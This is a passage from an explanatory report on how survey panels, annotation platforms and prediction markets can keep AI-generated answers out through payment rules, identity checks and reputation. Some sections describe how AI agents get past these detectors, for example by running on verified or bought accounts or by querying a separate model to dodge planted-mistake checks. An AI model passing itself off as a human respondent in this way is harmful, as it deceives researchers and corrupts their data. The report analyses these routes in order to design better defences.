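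Insiders are a harder case because their bets make the price more accurate. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* describes more than 210,000 suspicious Polymarket bets over two years that won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million. Identity rules will discourage some of this trading, and the price will then no longer reflect what those traders knew. That may be worth accepting, since other traders pay for the insiders' profits and will leave if they expect to be cheated.

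A bet adds no information if the trader can arrange the result. A paper co-written by Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University (SMU) found bursts of bitcoin buying or selling on Binance in the last seconds before short Polymarket contracts settled. SMU estimates that this shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary to sophisticated traders. Settling contracts on an average price over several minutes would make this manipulation more expensive. In September the US regulator, the CFTC, also warned exchanges about contracts on whether someone will say a particular word or attend an event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* describes these contracts as especially open to manipulation.

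Capping bets would limit the biggest bots, but it would also limit informed traders. PredictIt, an older US market, let each trader put no more than $850 into a contract. In the 2024 presidential race it scored 0.219, worse than the uncapped markets but better than the polling models. Crane and Strumpf also found that PredictIt traders' bets in 2016 matched their registered party more closely than Kalshi traders' later bets matched the politics of their home areas. With a low cap, traders who bet for profit could not put in enough money to outweigh those who bet with their party.

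## Which payment rules make faking unprofitable?

A prediction market can pay for accuracy because the outcome of the predicted event shows who was right. Most buyers of human judgment have no such outcome to check against, so they must reward good work another way. A payment rule discourages AI impersonation only if an AI system can't earn the reward as easily as a person can.

### Paying for correct answers

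Suppose an annotation buyer knows the right answers to 20 yes/no questions. A careful person gets 80% of them right, a chatbot gets 90%, and someone clicking at random gets 50%. Their average earnings under five payment rules would be:

| Payment rule | Careful person | Chatbot | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 for finishing | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 cents per right answer | $1.60 | $1.80 | $1.00 |
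| 10 cents per right answer, minus 10 cents per wrong one | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0 |
| 10 cents per right answer, minus 40 cents per wrong one | $0 | $1.00 | −$3.00 |
| $2 for at least 16 right answers | $1.26 | $1.91 | $0.01 |

Flat pay rewards finishing the task, and raising it attracts impostors as well as people. The other four rules reward accuracy and deal well with random clicking, but each pays the chatbot more than the careful person, except on questions that people answer more accurately.

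Bonuses seem to motivate people. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73.0% of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed said a bonus would make them try harder, while 49.3% said the same of higher regular pay. These are workers' own predictions, and *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing bonuses for paid studies, cautions that a large bonus may not improve work.

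In *Artificial Effort* (2026), promising an AI model 50 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference to its accuracy, even when the prompt told the model it was a human participant. But the operator who collects the money does respond to bonuses. On ten such questions, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would earn its operator an extra $4.50, for a few cents in running costs.

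Penalties for wrong answers can drive out people before they drive out AI. At 40 cents per mistake, the careful person in the table earns nothing and would leave, while the chatbot still makes a dollar. Those who stay would also have more reason to use a chatbot. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered an experiment in September, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, to test whether people will pay more for AI help when mistakes cost them more.

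Buyers can save money by having an AI system grade the work and award the bonuses, but this may lower the quality of the work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which workers who knew an AI system would judge them produced more work, but of lower quality, and were more likely to use outside tools, including chatbots.

### Hidden questions with known answers

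Buyers who know the answers to only a few questions can hide those questions in the job and base the bonus on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good hidden questions have a clear answer and look like the rest of the job. For a task in which annotators chose the better of two chatbot replies, they picked the pairs for which a reward model's prediction was most certain.

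The team tried these questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific and compared them with ordinary attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the hidden questions right did better on the rest of the job than those who didn't, and the attention checks produced a smaller gap. The experiment shows that such questions identify careful annotators, but not how much the bonus improved anyone's work.

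These hidden questions are a poor defence against AI because a model chose them for being easy to predict. On most of the datasets the team examined, the reward model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, and a chatbot would probably do well on those pairs too. To catch a chatbot, a buyer needs questions that people get right and models get wrong, like the image puzzles that catch survey agents. But such puzzles look nothing like a choice between two replies, so an operator could spot them and answer them by hand.

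An annotator who knows what score earns the bonus also has no financial reason to put in more effort than it takes to pass. Liu's team shows mathematically that, as a result, the buyer's loss from not seeing the annotator's effort shrinks slowly as the number of hidden questions, *n*, grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 25 hidden questions to 100 cuts the loss by a little over half.

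### When the chatbot is usually right

Some annotation tools show workers an AI system's answer and pay them to correct it. Workers are tempted to accept the answer without reading the question, and the temptation grows as the AI system improves.

Suppose a worker can check an AI system's answer with 10 cents' worth of effort, and checking catches every mistake. If the AI system is wrong one time in five, checking raises the worker's chance of submitting a right answer by 20 percentage points, so a payment of 50 cents per right answer is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the AI system is wrong one time in a hundred, the payment has to be $10, and if it is wrong one time in a thousand, $100.

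Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to make faking unprofitable grows without limit as the AI system's error rate approaches zero. This holds for simple bonuses and for rules that use hidden questions or agreement between workers. Some complicated rules slow the growth but do not cap the payment.

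Their solution is to plant mistakes. In the same example, the buyer could make the AI system give a wrong answer on one question in ten and pay $1 to workers who correct it. Checking then earns a worker 10 cents a question on average, however accurate the system is on the others. In simulations, the method cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. The simulated workers behaved as the theory assumes, and the researchers did not test the method on real workers.

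Buyers can plant mistakes in an AI system's answers and pay a bonus to workers who catch them, but a worker can try to earn the bonus by pasting the question alone into another model. That model isn't given the planted answer, so it will probably get the question right. Yin's team suggests that a buyer who doesn't control the AI system could add questions the system is known to get wrong. They concede that this may distort the data. There will also be fewer such questions as models improve.

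Buyers can also pay people to think for themselves. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, such payments reduced overreliance on AI advice. This approach suits buyers who supply the advice and can see when someone departs from it, but not buyers whose workers consult their own chatbots.

### Deposits, delayed payment and daily limits

Buyers can also fine participants they catch using AI, so an impostor's profit depends on the risk of getting caught rather than on the accuracy of the answers. For example, they can collect a deposit and keep it if the participant fails a check.

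A survey might pay $1.50 and cost an AI agent's operator $0.05 to complete. If a check catches the agent in one survey out of 20, and the operator then loses both the payment and a deposit, a deposit above $27.50 makes the average survey unprofitable. If the same check wrongly flags honest people once in 100 surveys, they lose an average of 29 cents a survey in pay and deposits, about a fifth of their pay. If it flags them as often as it flags agents, they earn only five cents a survey. The deposit is therefore fair only if the check rarely flags honest people. Many people who take surveys for a few dollars also couldn't afford a $27.50 deposit.

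Delaying payment has a similar effect without asking anyone for cash. If a panel holds back each member's last 20 payments, an operator whose agent is caught loses $30. A $30 account would then have to complete 44 surveys instead of 24 to break even, assuming the panel accepts nine answers in ten. The delay also gives the platform time to compare a member's answers across studies. But honest members have to trust that the money will come. Late or unpaid bonuses were the main worry in the survey of Mechanical Turk workers, one of whom pointed out that regular payments had a 30-day deadline while bonuses had none.

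Daily limits lengthen the time an impostor takes to recover the cost of an account, but don't change what it earns from each survey. At a gain of $1.30 a survey, a $30 account pays for itself in three days at ten surveys a day, and in 24 days at one a day. If the platform reviews accounts every two weeks and catches the agent at the first review, the operator makes $152 on each account at ten surveys a day. At one a day, the operator loses $11.80 on each account, so buying more accounts increases the loss.

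A limit of 30 ten-minute surveys a day, or five hours' work, would hardly affect honest members, while an agent running around the clock could complete 144 without a limit. Limits may also improve honest work. One worker in the Mechanical Turk survey said that very high pay made people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others took them.

### A trial of pay, bonuses and sanctions

An experiment now under way should give better evidence on several of these rules. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), registered in April, describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans on Prolific and about 1,000 people on other platforms. Participants solve probability problems, give opinions, summarise text and label data.

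The experiment tests 24 combinations of base pay (high or low), bonus (none, small or large), tools that discourage AI use (present or absent) and sanctions (none, or a moral appeal combined with a fine). The researchers look for AI use in typing, mouse movements, pasting, tab switching, the wording of answers and participants' own reports.

The design separates adverse selection from moral hazard, which observational studies mix together. To test for adverse selection, the researchers set base pay in the study's listing, so people know it before they sign up and it can change who takes part. To test for moral hazard, they assign bonuses, tools and sanctions to individuals, so the effects mostly show how people behave once they have joined.

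The trial runs until 31 December 2026, and the team had published no results by early December. The team will have trouble measuring effects on rare behaviour. If only 1% of participants use AI, that is about 15 of the 1,500 Prolific members without the prevention tools, and a drop to seven or eight among those with the tools could easily be chance. The summarising task should be more informative, because about a third of Prolific workers used a chatbot for similar work in 2023. Since the moral appeal always comes with the fine, the trial can't show which of them works.

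### Scoring people against each other

Accuracy bonuses need an answer that is already known, while *proper scoring rules*, which reward honest forecasts, can be applied once the outcome is known. One such rule pays $1 minus the forecast's Brier score. Someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance expects to earn 76 cents for saying 40%, 75 cents for saying 50% and 60 cents for saying it won't happen. The honest forecast has the highest expected payment, unlike in the Amazon review survey, whose payment rule rewarded extreme answers. An AI forecaster can earn this reward as easily as a person can.

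*Peer prediction* extends the idea to questions with no outcome by scoring each participant against other participants' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which *Management Science* published in 2005. They first explain why simply paying people to agree doesn't work.

In a kettle version of their example, half of all models are good and please 85% of buyers, and the other half are poor and please 45%. A buyer whose kettle leaks should suspect a poor model, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer of the same model will be pleased. If the site pays reviewers for agreeing with the next review, this buyer is most likely to be paid for claiming to be happy.

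Miller and his co-authors instead have the site turn each review into a forecast of the next one. A good review becomes a 71% forecast that the next buyer will be pleased, and a bad review becomes a 54% forecast. The site then scores the forecast against the next review, using a proper scoring rule. Under the rule they use, a disappointed buyer loses 0.69 points on average by telling the truth and 0.75 by lying, so honesty is better as long as the next reviewer is honest too. But if all the reviewers agree to praise everything, each loses only 0.34 points.

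Later versions remove the gain from that kind of collusion by subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway. A participant's score is how often they agree with another participant on the same question, minus how often their answers match on different questions. For example, two people who each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, independently, are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If half the right answers are "yes", their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so each scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

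Two impostors using the same chatbot do far better, because they also share its mistakes:

| Pair | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Two copies of one chatbot | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |
| A chatbot right 90% of the time and a verified person | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Two people who always answer "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

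The rule works well against laziness, since always saying "yes" earns nothing. But it pays copies of a chatbot two and a half times as much as honest people. Pairing every participant with a verified person doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot still scores 0.24. It is right more often than an honest person, so its answers better predict what another person will say. Peer prediction rewards information regardless of its source. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses the method to evaluate and train language models, with no human participants.

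### Allowing for what a chatbot would say

Buyers can ask a chatbot the same questions and pay people only for what they add to its answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a score that subtracts matches between a participant's answer to one question and someone else's answer to another. It counts those matches only when the buyer's chatbot gave the same answer to both questions.

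In the example above, if the impostors use the buyer's chatbot, two copies now agree on 90.5% of those different questions, because nearly all copies say "yes" wherever the buyer's chatbot did. Their score falls from 0.45 to 0.045. A copy paired with a person scores 0.024, and two people score 0.065, so honest work pays best again.

The advantage is small, though. With one comparison per question, luck typically moves a score by about 0.15 over 20 questions, so payment by score would depend mostly on luck unless each person answered hundreds of questions. The advantage also disappears if the impostors use a chatbot whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the buyer's chatbot, in which case they score 0.245. If the buyer's chatbot is right 99% of the time, two honest people score only 0.007, because they can add almost nothing to its answers.

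The researchers tested the method on two sets of labels from crowd workers. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers had compared pairs of chatbot replies to 10,461 prompts. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured the chance that each method would score a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater.

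The new method scored 0.85 on the chatbot comparisons, compared with 0.70 for the rule that subtracts ordinary agreement and 0.65 for counting agreements. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the older rule scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than guessing. The gain was much smaller on the comments, for example from 0.89 to 0.91 for toxicity.

The method needs no written text, so it is one of the few that can check answers that are only clicks. But the cheaters were simulated, and GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models tested. Models that come closer to human judgment would leave less for people to add. When impostors use many different models, an older statistical method works well because the cheaters no longer agree with one another. If the buyer doesn't know which model impostors are using, Zhang and Pang's team suggests scoring each worker against several and keeping the lowest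 score. The mathematical guarantee fails if workers form their own answer and then blend it with the chatbot's.

### Opinions and experiences nobody can confirm

Survey researchers often ask about something only the respondent knows, whereas two annotators can look at the same comment. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a payment rule for such survey questions, called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

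Suppose patients report in a survey whether a psoriasis drug made them dizzy. They predict on average that 20% will say "yes", and 30% do. Each "yes" earns ln(30/20), or 0.41 points, and each "no" earns ln(70/80), or −0.13. Patients also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. Honest answers tend to score higher because people tend to treat their own experience as evidence about others. A patient who felt dizzy expects dizziness to be more common than the other patients think, and so expects "yes" to score higher. This works in large groups if the others are also honest.

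A chatbot could do well under this rule without having taken the drug. If it has read the clinical trials, it may know that 30% of patients get dizzy and guess that most patients would say 20%. It can then answer "yes" every time and predict the share of each answer better than the patients do. This is possible because the rule tests what people know about the group, and the group's experience may already be in print.

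Some people's answers don't help predict anyone else's. Knowing one patient's knee pain this morning, for example, barely helps predict another's, so their answers to the same question match no more often than they would by chance. Under peer prediction, a true report and an invented one then both earn zero on average. Miller and his co-authors' method depends on answers being related, so it can't separate true reports from invented ones in these cases.

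Most survey questions fall in between, because opinions vary with age, income and party in ways that a chatbot playing a persona can imitate. No rule of this kind can therefore establish that a patient exists, so a buyer who wants real patients has to find out who is answering.

### Paying for AI help that people disclose

A survey panel could let people use AI openly instead of trying to stop them. *Hybrid Panels*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the German institute GESIS, proposes a panel in which people and language models share the work. A model might suggest answers, fill in skipped questions or answer on someone's behalf, and people would regularly check its predictions about them.

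In June, the team asked 1,201 Prolific members in Germany whether they would join a panel. For an ordinary panel, 83% said they probably would, compared with 69% for one with AI. The share who said "very likely" was 42% for the ordinary panel and 26% for the AI panel. Participants also rated versions of the AI panel that differed in pay, in how sensitive the data was and in how much the AI could do without asking. The most popular combination was higher pay (€20.85 an hour instead of €13.90), less sensitive data and an AI that acted only when told to.

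These are stated intentions, and nobody had yet joined such a panel. People who liked the idea were more positive about AI, more often men and further to the right politically than those who didn't, so a panel that recruited only willing people would start out unrepresentative.

Allowing AI help doesn't by itself give people a reason to disclose it. Suppose a panel pays $1 for a person's own answer and 30 cents for one that a model wrote and the person checked. A participant who passes off the model's answer as their own still gets $1 if nobody notices. If the only punishment is losing that payment, hiding the AI earns more on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 70%. If the participant would also lose an account worth $200 in future surveys, disclosing earns more once that chance is above about one in 290. Paying the same for both kinds of answer would remove the reason to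 hide, but it would also encourage everyone to let the model do the work.

The checking is also vulnerable to the problem that Yin's team described, because people have less reason to read the model's suggestions when it predicts their views well. The panel could occasionally show people a prediction that contradicts one of their earlier answers and pay them for correcting it. An impostor with a record of the earlier answers could pass that test too, but would have to keep a consistent set of answers for every account.

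## Do identity checks and reputation systems hold up?

Payment rules can't show that a patient exists, so platforms also check who is behind each account. A good check forces an operator to find a real person for every account and makes a ban hard to evade. But people sell, rent and lend accounts that have already passed the check, and no identity check shows who wrote a particular answer.

### What each check proves

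Typing in a code from a text message proves that someone could read messages sent to that number at that moment. US codes cost about 26 cents each in bulk, so this check barely slows down someone running fake accounts. The survey company Verasight describes its own safeguards in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) and says it accepts only mobile numbers from a paid US carrier, which rules out free internet numbers.

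A platform can refuse to pay two members into the same payment account, so an operator running several memberships has to open several accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that asking for a credit card adds little because virtual cards satisfy the check, and that it excludes some poorer people who have no card.

Matching a selfie to a government document shows that the two faces look alike, but not that the selfie or the document is genuine. Adler's group warned in 2024 that AI tools could already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a fake driving licence, and that criminals could buy photos of real people holding up their passports. A platform can pay to have licence details compared with official US records, but the service the group described did not include the official photo, so it could not detect a replaced picture.

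Matching a member's details to public records, such as the voter file or car ownership, proves that a person with those details exists, but not that the member is that person. This may be why voter-file matching made Pew's poll worse.

When a panel recruits by postal address, it chooses which households to invite. A panel that invites 20,000 of roughly 130 million US households picks about one in 6,500, so an operator who controlled 50 addresses would have less than a 1% chance of receiving an invitation. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers may have to go back to this method and to student samples. Recruiting by address is the strongest of these defences against people who want many accounts, but an invited household can still have an AI agent answer the survey.

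*Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique living person, ideally without revealing who. The best-known system is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. World ID uses a spherical camera called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises and confirm that they have not signed up before (Torpey 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*).

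Adler's group, which included OpenAI and Microsoft researchers, proposed a more general version that doesn't require eye scans. An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each eligible person one credential, which stays on their phone. When someone joins a survey panel, the phone produces a mathematical proof that its owner holds a valid credential that hasn't been used there. The panel learns nothing else about the person, and the issuer doesn't learn which panel they joined. The panel could later ban the credential without knowing who holds it.

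The group wants several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. A person could then hold several credentials, and a panel that accepted four issuers could end up with four accounts per person. That is still far fewer than an operator can open with text-message codes.

### Checking the person does not check the answer

All of these checks try to tie an account to a person, but none of them verifies that this person gave the answers. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?* gives the example of an imaginary store manager in Miami who opens a $2.50 survey after a long shift, reaches a question that needs a written answer, and has his browser's agent do the rest. He would pass every check above because he is who he says he is.

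Bradley calls Prolific's identity verification "bank-grade", yet 68% of the weekly ChatGPT users Sehgal's team studied on Prolific had used the chatbot on a study at least once.

Checking more often narrows the gap but doesn't close it. World's product for Zoom calls compares the Orb photograph, a live selfie and the video feed, then puts a badge on the caller's picture. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days. If a survey panel did the same, a member could pass the check in the morning and leave an agent running until the next one. In March 2026 World also introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act for verified people, according to Biometric Update. A credential used that way shows that a person is responsible for the agent, but a survey client needs to know that the person answered the questions.

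Adler and colleagues accept this limit. They expect that someone might pass their one account to an AI system, and that the website would struggle to notice. They argue that the credential still restricts how many accounts one person can misuse. That matters a great deal for a poll that 52 fake responses could swing, but it does nothing to stop thousands of genuine members from each occasionally giving a survey to an AI.

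For those members, *Who Answered This Survey?* recommends making it easier to answer than to delegate, for instance by asking for two or three words or a fifteen-second spoken reply. Shorter questions would probably help, but speech is a weaker safeguard because AI systems can already talk in a realistic human voice.

### The trade in accounts

AlgorithmWatch reporters who tried to buy an Outlier account also learned how sellers get them. Posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome, they joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for Bartolome's address and phone number so that he could open an account in that name. A text message from Outlier arrived on the Spanish phone, followed by a request for photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. The man said he got ten such accounts ready for work each day.

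This method needs no forged documents, because a real resident passes the check and someone else uses the account. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification, and these accounts could have done so. Location checks did not stop the trade either. Six Kenyan workers answered a second advertisement, and all said they could get round these checks by routing their connection through a home in the right country. Facebook posts also offered accounts on Prolific and CrowdGen, another annotation platform, though the reporters did not test whether those were real.

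Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that an investigation found at least 100 Facebook groups dealing in annotation accounts, about 40 of which were removed for policy violations. Some sellers make accounts to order. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where people do jobs for software, reports prices of $12 to $15 an account, with up to 100 openings at a time. At $15, an agent that gains $1.30 a survey would recover the cost on its twelfth survey.

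Some accounts are stolen. Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a summary of the European police agency's 2025 report on cybercrime, describes criminals selling, reselling and repackaging stolen logins and personal data. That report covers crime in general, so it can't be used to estimate how many panel accounts are stolen. CloudResearch claims that "you can’t fake being human at account creation", but concedes in the same article that an operator could use stolen identities or compromised accounts, and argues only that this is hard to do on a large scale.

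People can also buy an account that already has a good record. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) studied Fameswap, a website where people buy and sell established YouTube, TikTok and Instagram accounts. The site verifies that the seller controls the account, holds the money until the sale is complete and settles disputes, so its buyers are better protected than AlgorithmWatch's reporters were.

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that someone can defeat checks based on account age and posting rate by buying an old account with a believable history. It suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour, such as six quiet years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but does not test the idea. A survey panel could look for similar changes in a member's answers, writing and hours of activity. This would work least well against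 a seller who had used an agent from the start, since the account's behaviour would not change.

People have bought and sold proof-of-personhood credentials. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* cites a 2023 report in a Chinese publication that people in China, where Worldcoin was unavailable, were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia and Kenya for as little as $30. Worldcoin replied that the main problem was the sale of verified World IDs through black-market apps. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT has since alleged that a black market in verified accounts undermines the project, but the article gives no figures to support this.

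### A good record as a deposit

A platform that can't tie answers to people can still make members afraid of losing their accounts. An account with a good record brings in work, so it acts like a deposit that the platform can confiscate.

Let *v* be what an honest member earns from the panel each week, *g* the extra that cheating would bring in, and *d* the chance each week that the panel bans a cheat. Let *δ* be what a dollar next week is worth to the member today. It is slightly less than one, because people prefer money sooner and because they may leave the panel anyway. The member's earnings from next week onwards are worth δv/(1 − δ) today. Cheating risks losing that sum with probability *d*, so it fails to pay if

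g < vδd / (1 − δ)

With *v* at $10, *d* at 2% and *δ* at 0.99, the future earnings are worth $990 and the limit on *g* is $19.80 a week. The limit is the same for someone who plans to cheat every week. An agent that gains $1.30 on each extra survey would therefore have to complete at least 16 extra surveys a week for cheating to be worth the risk. Limiting how many surveys each member can take keeps *g* below that limit.

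The deposit only works if the platform catches cheaters. If the weekly chance of a ban is 0.1% instead of 2%, the limit falls to 99 cents. Researchers accepted 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal's team found on Prolific, so the chance of a ban for that kind of cheating may be very low. Approval ratings have the same weakness, because they fall only when buyers object. All of Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants had ratings above 98%, yet most of one group showed signs of chatbot use.

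The size of the deposit also depends on who holds the account. These are the figures for different holders when the weekly chance of a ban is 2%:

| Account holder | What a ban costs them | Weekly gain needed for cheating to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Member earning $10 a week, δ = 0.99 | $990 | $19.80 |
| Member earning $10 a week who will probably leave soon, δ = 0.9 | $90 | $1.80 |
| Someone who paid $70 for the account | $70 | $1.40 |
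| Someone who paid $30 for the account | $30 | $0.60 |
| Someone who can open another for $1.24 | $1.24 | $0.02 |

A person who buys accounts would not have earned $10 a week from them through honest work, so a ban costs only the price of a replacement. A buyer who had to pay $990 for a good account would be as careful with it as its original owner, but reporters and researchers have found asking prices far below that. Bans matter even less to an operator with many accounts, because the others keep earning while the operator replaces the banned one.

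### Why new names are a problem

Economists studied this problem well before chatbots. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a game in which strangers meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other player loses 1. When players must keep their names, others can punish a cheat in the next round, and cooperation lasts. When new names are free, a cheat can return as an apparent newcomer.

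Cooperation can survive when new names are free if newcomers "pay their dues", which in the game means letting established players cheat them. Nobody then gains by cheating and starting again under a new name. But honest newcomers get cheated too, and Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the dues leave everyone with about 5% less than full cooperation would bring.

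Paying new members less at first may work even less well on a survey panel, because an agent's time costs almost nothing. If a panel pays new members $0.50 instead of $1.50 for each of their first 20 surveys, a person who values the ten minutes each survey takes at $1 loses $10 and may well quit. An agent that gets nine in ten of its surveys accepted still makes $8 after costs. A panel would do better to ask for something that software can't easily supply, like a visit in person.

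Entry fees have a similar flaw. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a fee large enough to stop rich players from cheating and rejoining drives poor players away. On survey panels, the rich player is an operator with $10,000 to invest, and the poor players are the people who take surveys for a dollar or two.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined the related problem of one actor posing as many in computer networks, and its reasoning also applies here. Suppose a site has no trusted authority to verify identities, and asks each account to prove it is separate by doing some work, such as solving a puzzle. An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest user can then support 100 accounts. If the site doesn't test all the accounts at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resources and support any number. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones fails once an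 attacker has enough accounts to meet the requirement, because those accounts can vouch for unlimited others. Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can prevent such attacks under realistic conditions.

A survey panel is a central authority, so it could in principle escape this result, but only to the extent that it can tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for doing this, that in practice it takes manual or in-person checks, and that the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

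Friedman and Resnick had already designed an authority that could certify a person's pseudonym without seeing it. In their illustration, you write your pseudonym on a sheet, seal it in an envelope with carbon paper, and sign the outside with your real name. The authority checks that you haven't applied before and signs the outside too, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. Encryption does the same job online, and the personhood credentials that Adler's group proposed descend from this idea.

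With credentials like these, an operator needs a new person for each new account. At the $30 that Chinese buyers reportedly paid for an iris scan, the first account would cost no more than the one in the break-even example. But a banned person can't supply another account, so the operator has to keep finding new people and the price should rise. How far it rises depends on how many people are willing to sell, which nobody has measured.

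### Do panels with stricter checks have fewer agents?

Studies have detected few AI agents on panels that keep lasting profiles of their members. Gordon's team flagged at most 1% of respondents outside Mechanical Turk. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science. There are several reasons to doubt that identity checks explain the lower rates.

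Gordon's low figure also covers marketplaces, which cannot follow a person's answers over time, according to Verasight, a competitor. If lasting identities kept agents out, the marketplaces should have had more agents. It is at least as likely that few people had tried to use agents anywhere, or that the detector missed capable agents everywhere.

Mechanical Turk had permanent worker IDs and approval ratings too, and it did worst. People sold the IDs on Facebook. Platforms also differ in what they pay, whom they admit, how strictly they ban members and which studies they run, and any of these could explain the gap. An agent running on a genuine member's account, or on a stolen one, would pass the identity check and might also pass the detector, in which case nobody would count it. A platform could learn more by asking a random half of its members to verify themselves again and having outsiders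 test both halves for AI.

Vendors' stronger claims need the same caution. Verasight says an AI agent would have to supply a US mobile number, match public records, respond from the registered location and give consistent answers across surveys. It adds that running an agent would have "no upside" because members can take only a limited number of surveys a week. That argument is plausible for a stranger who has to recover the price of an account, but wrong for an existing member who wants to save ten minutes and irrelevant to someone paying to sway a poll.

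### What the checks cost

A panel that stores passports alongside answers about illness or politics holds data that thieves and governments would want. The breach at Mercor exposed its contractors' biometric data. Workers are also seldom paid for taking this risk. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined advertisements on RentAHuman, a site publicised as a place where AI agents hire people. Some asked workers to reveal their identity or location, or to use a personal account, and workers could not tell this from the posted price.

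Regulators may decide that paying people to verify themselves invalidates their consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there, after finding that they had used gifts of cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order that October for much the same reason. Torpey reports that in 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World now says that it keeps a signed copy of the Orb image on the user's own phone. The US Institute for National Strategic Studies still warns that whoever controls the Orbs could gain a way to track people across borders.

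With personhood credentials, panels would not need to see any documents. But Adler and colleagues point out that a dishonest site could ask for a photo of someone's ID by claiming it was needed to renew the credential. Ordinary browser tracking would also continue.

Every identity requirement excludes some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. Scale AI has responded to account fraud by restricting users from some countries, according to Briefly, which also penalises honest workers there. World had about 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Roughly 1.1 million of them were in North America, or fewer than one person in 300, so a US panel that required World ID would draw on a tiny and probably unusual group. Opting out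 may eventually become difficult in parts of the digital economy, according to Fortune (2026), which would make the group more typical because people would have less choice about joining.

Checks also raise prices, especially when panels repeat them often. A 50-cent selfie check adds half a cent to each survey if a member passes it once and takes 100 surveys. Repeating the check before every survey would add a third to the cost of a survey that pays $1.50. Recruiting by address costs even more, since most of the expense comes before anyone answers a question.

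People may also be less candid once a panel knows who they are. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies that discovered one member was a fraud. The group agreed to have a coordinator verify that members really had premature babies. Many stopped posting, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. Friedman and Resnick add that support forums for people with AIDS could not work without some guarantee of anonymity.

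An identity check can distort a survey more than the fakes it removes, because some people answer less candidly when they can be identified. Suppose 20% of a panel's members use an illegal drug, and all of them would admit it anonymously. If an identity check leads a quarter of the drug users to deny it, the survey finds 15%. If there were no check and 5% of the answers came from AI agents that said "yes" half the time, the survey would find 21.5%. Agents would have to supply about one answer in six to cause an error as large as the check's. A personhood credential could avoid this problem if respondents believe that nobody can trace their answers, but Adler's group warns that some may not.

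## What is lost if human answers become scarce?

A batch of fake answers biases a survey's result in one direction, as does an identity check that makes drug users less candid. Interviewing more people doesn't remove this bias. Buyers who can't get enough genuine answers may settle for data that includes fake ones, or ask a model what people would have said. Either way, they can lose information that only people have.

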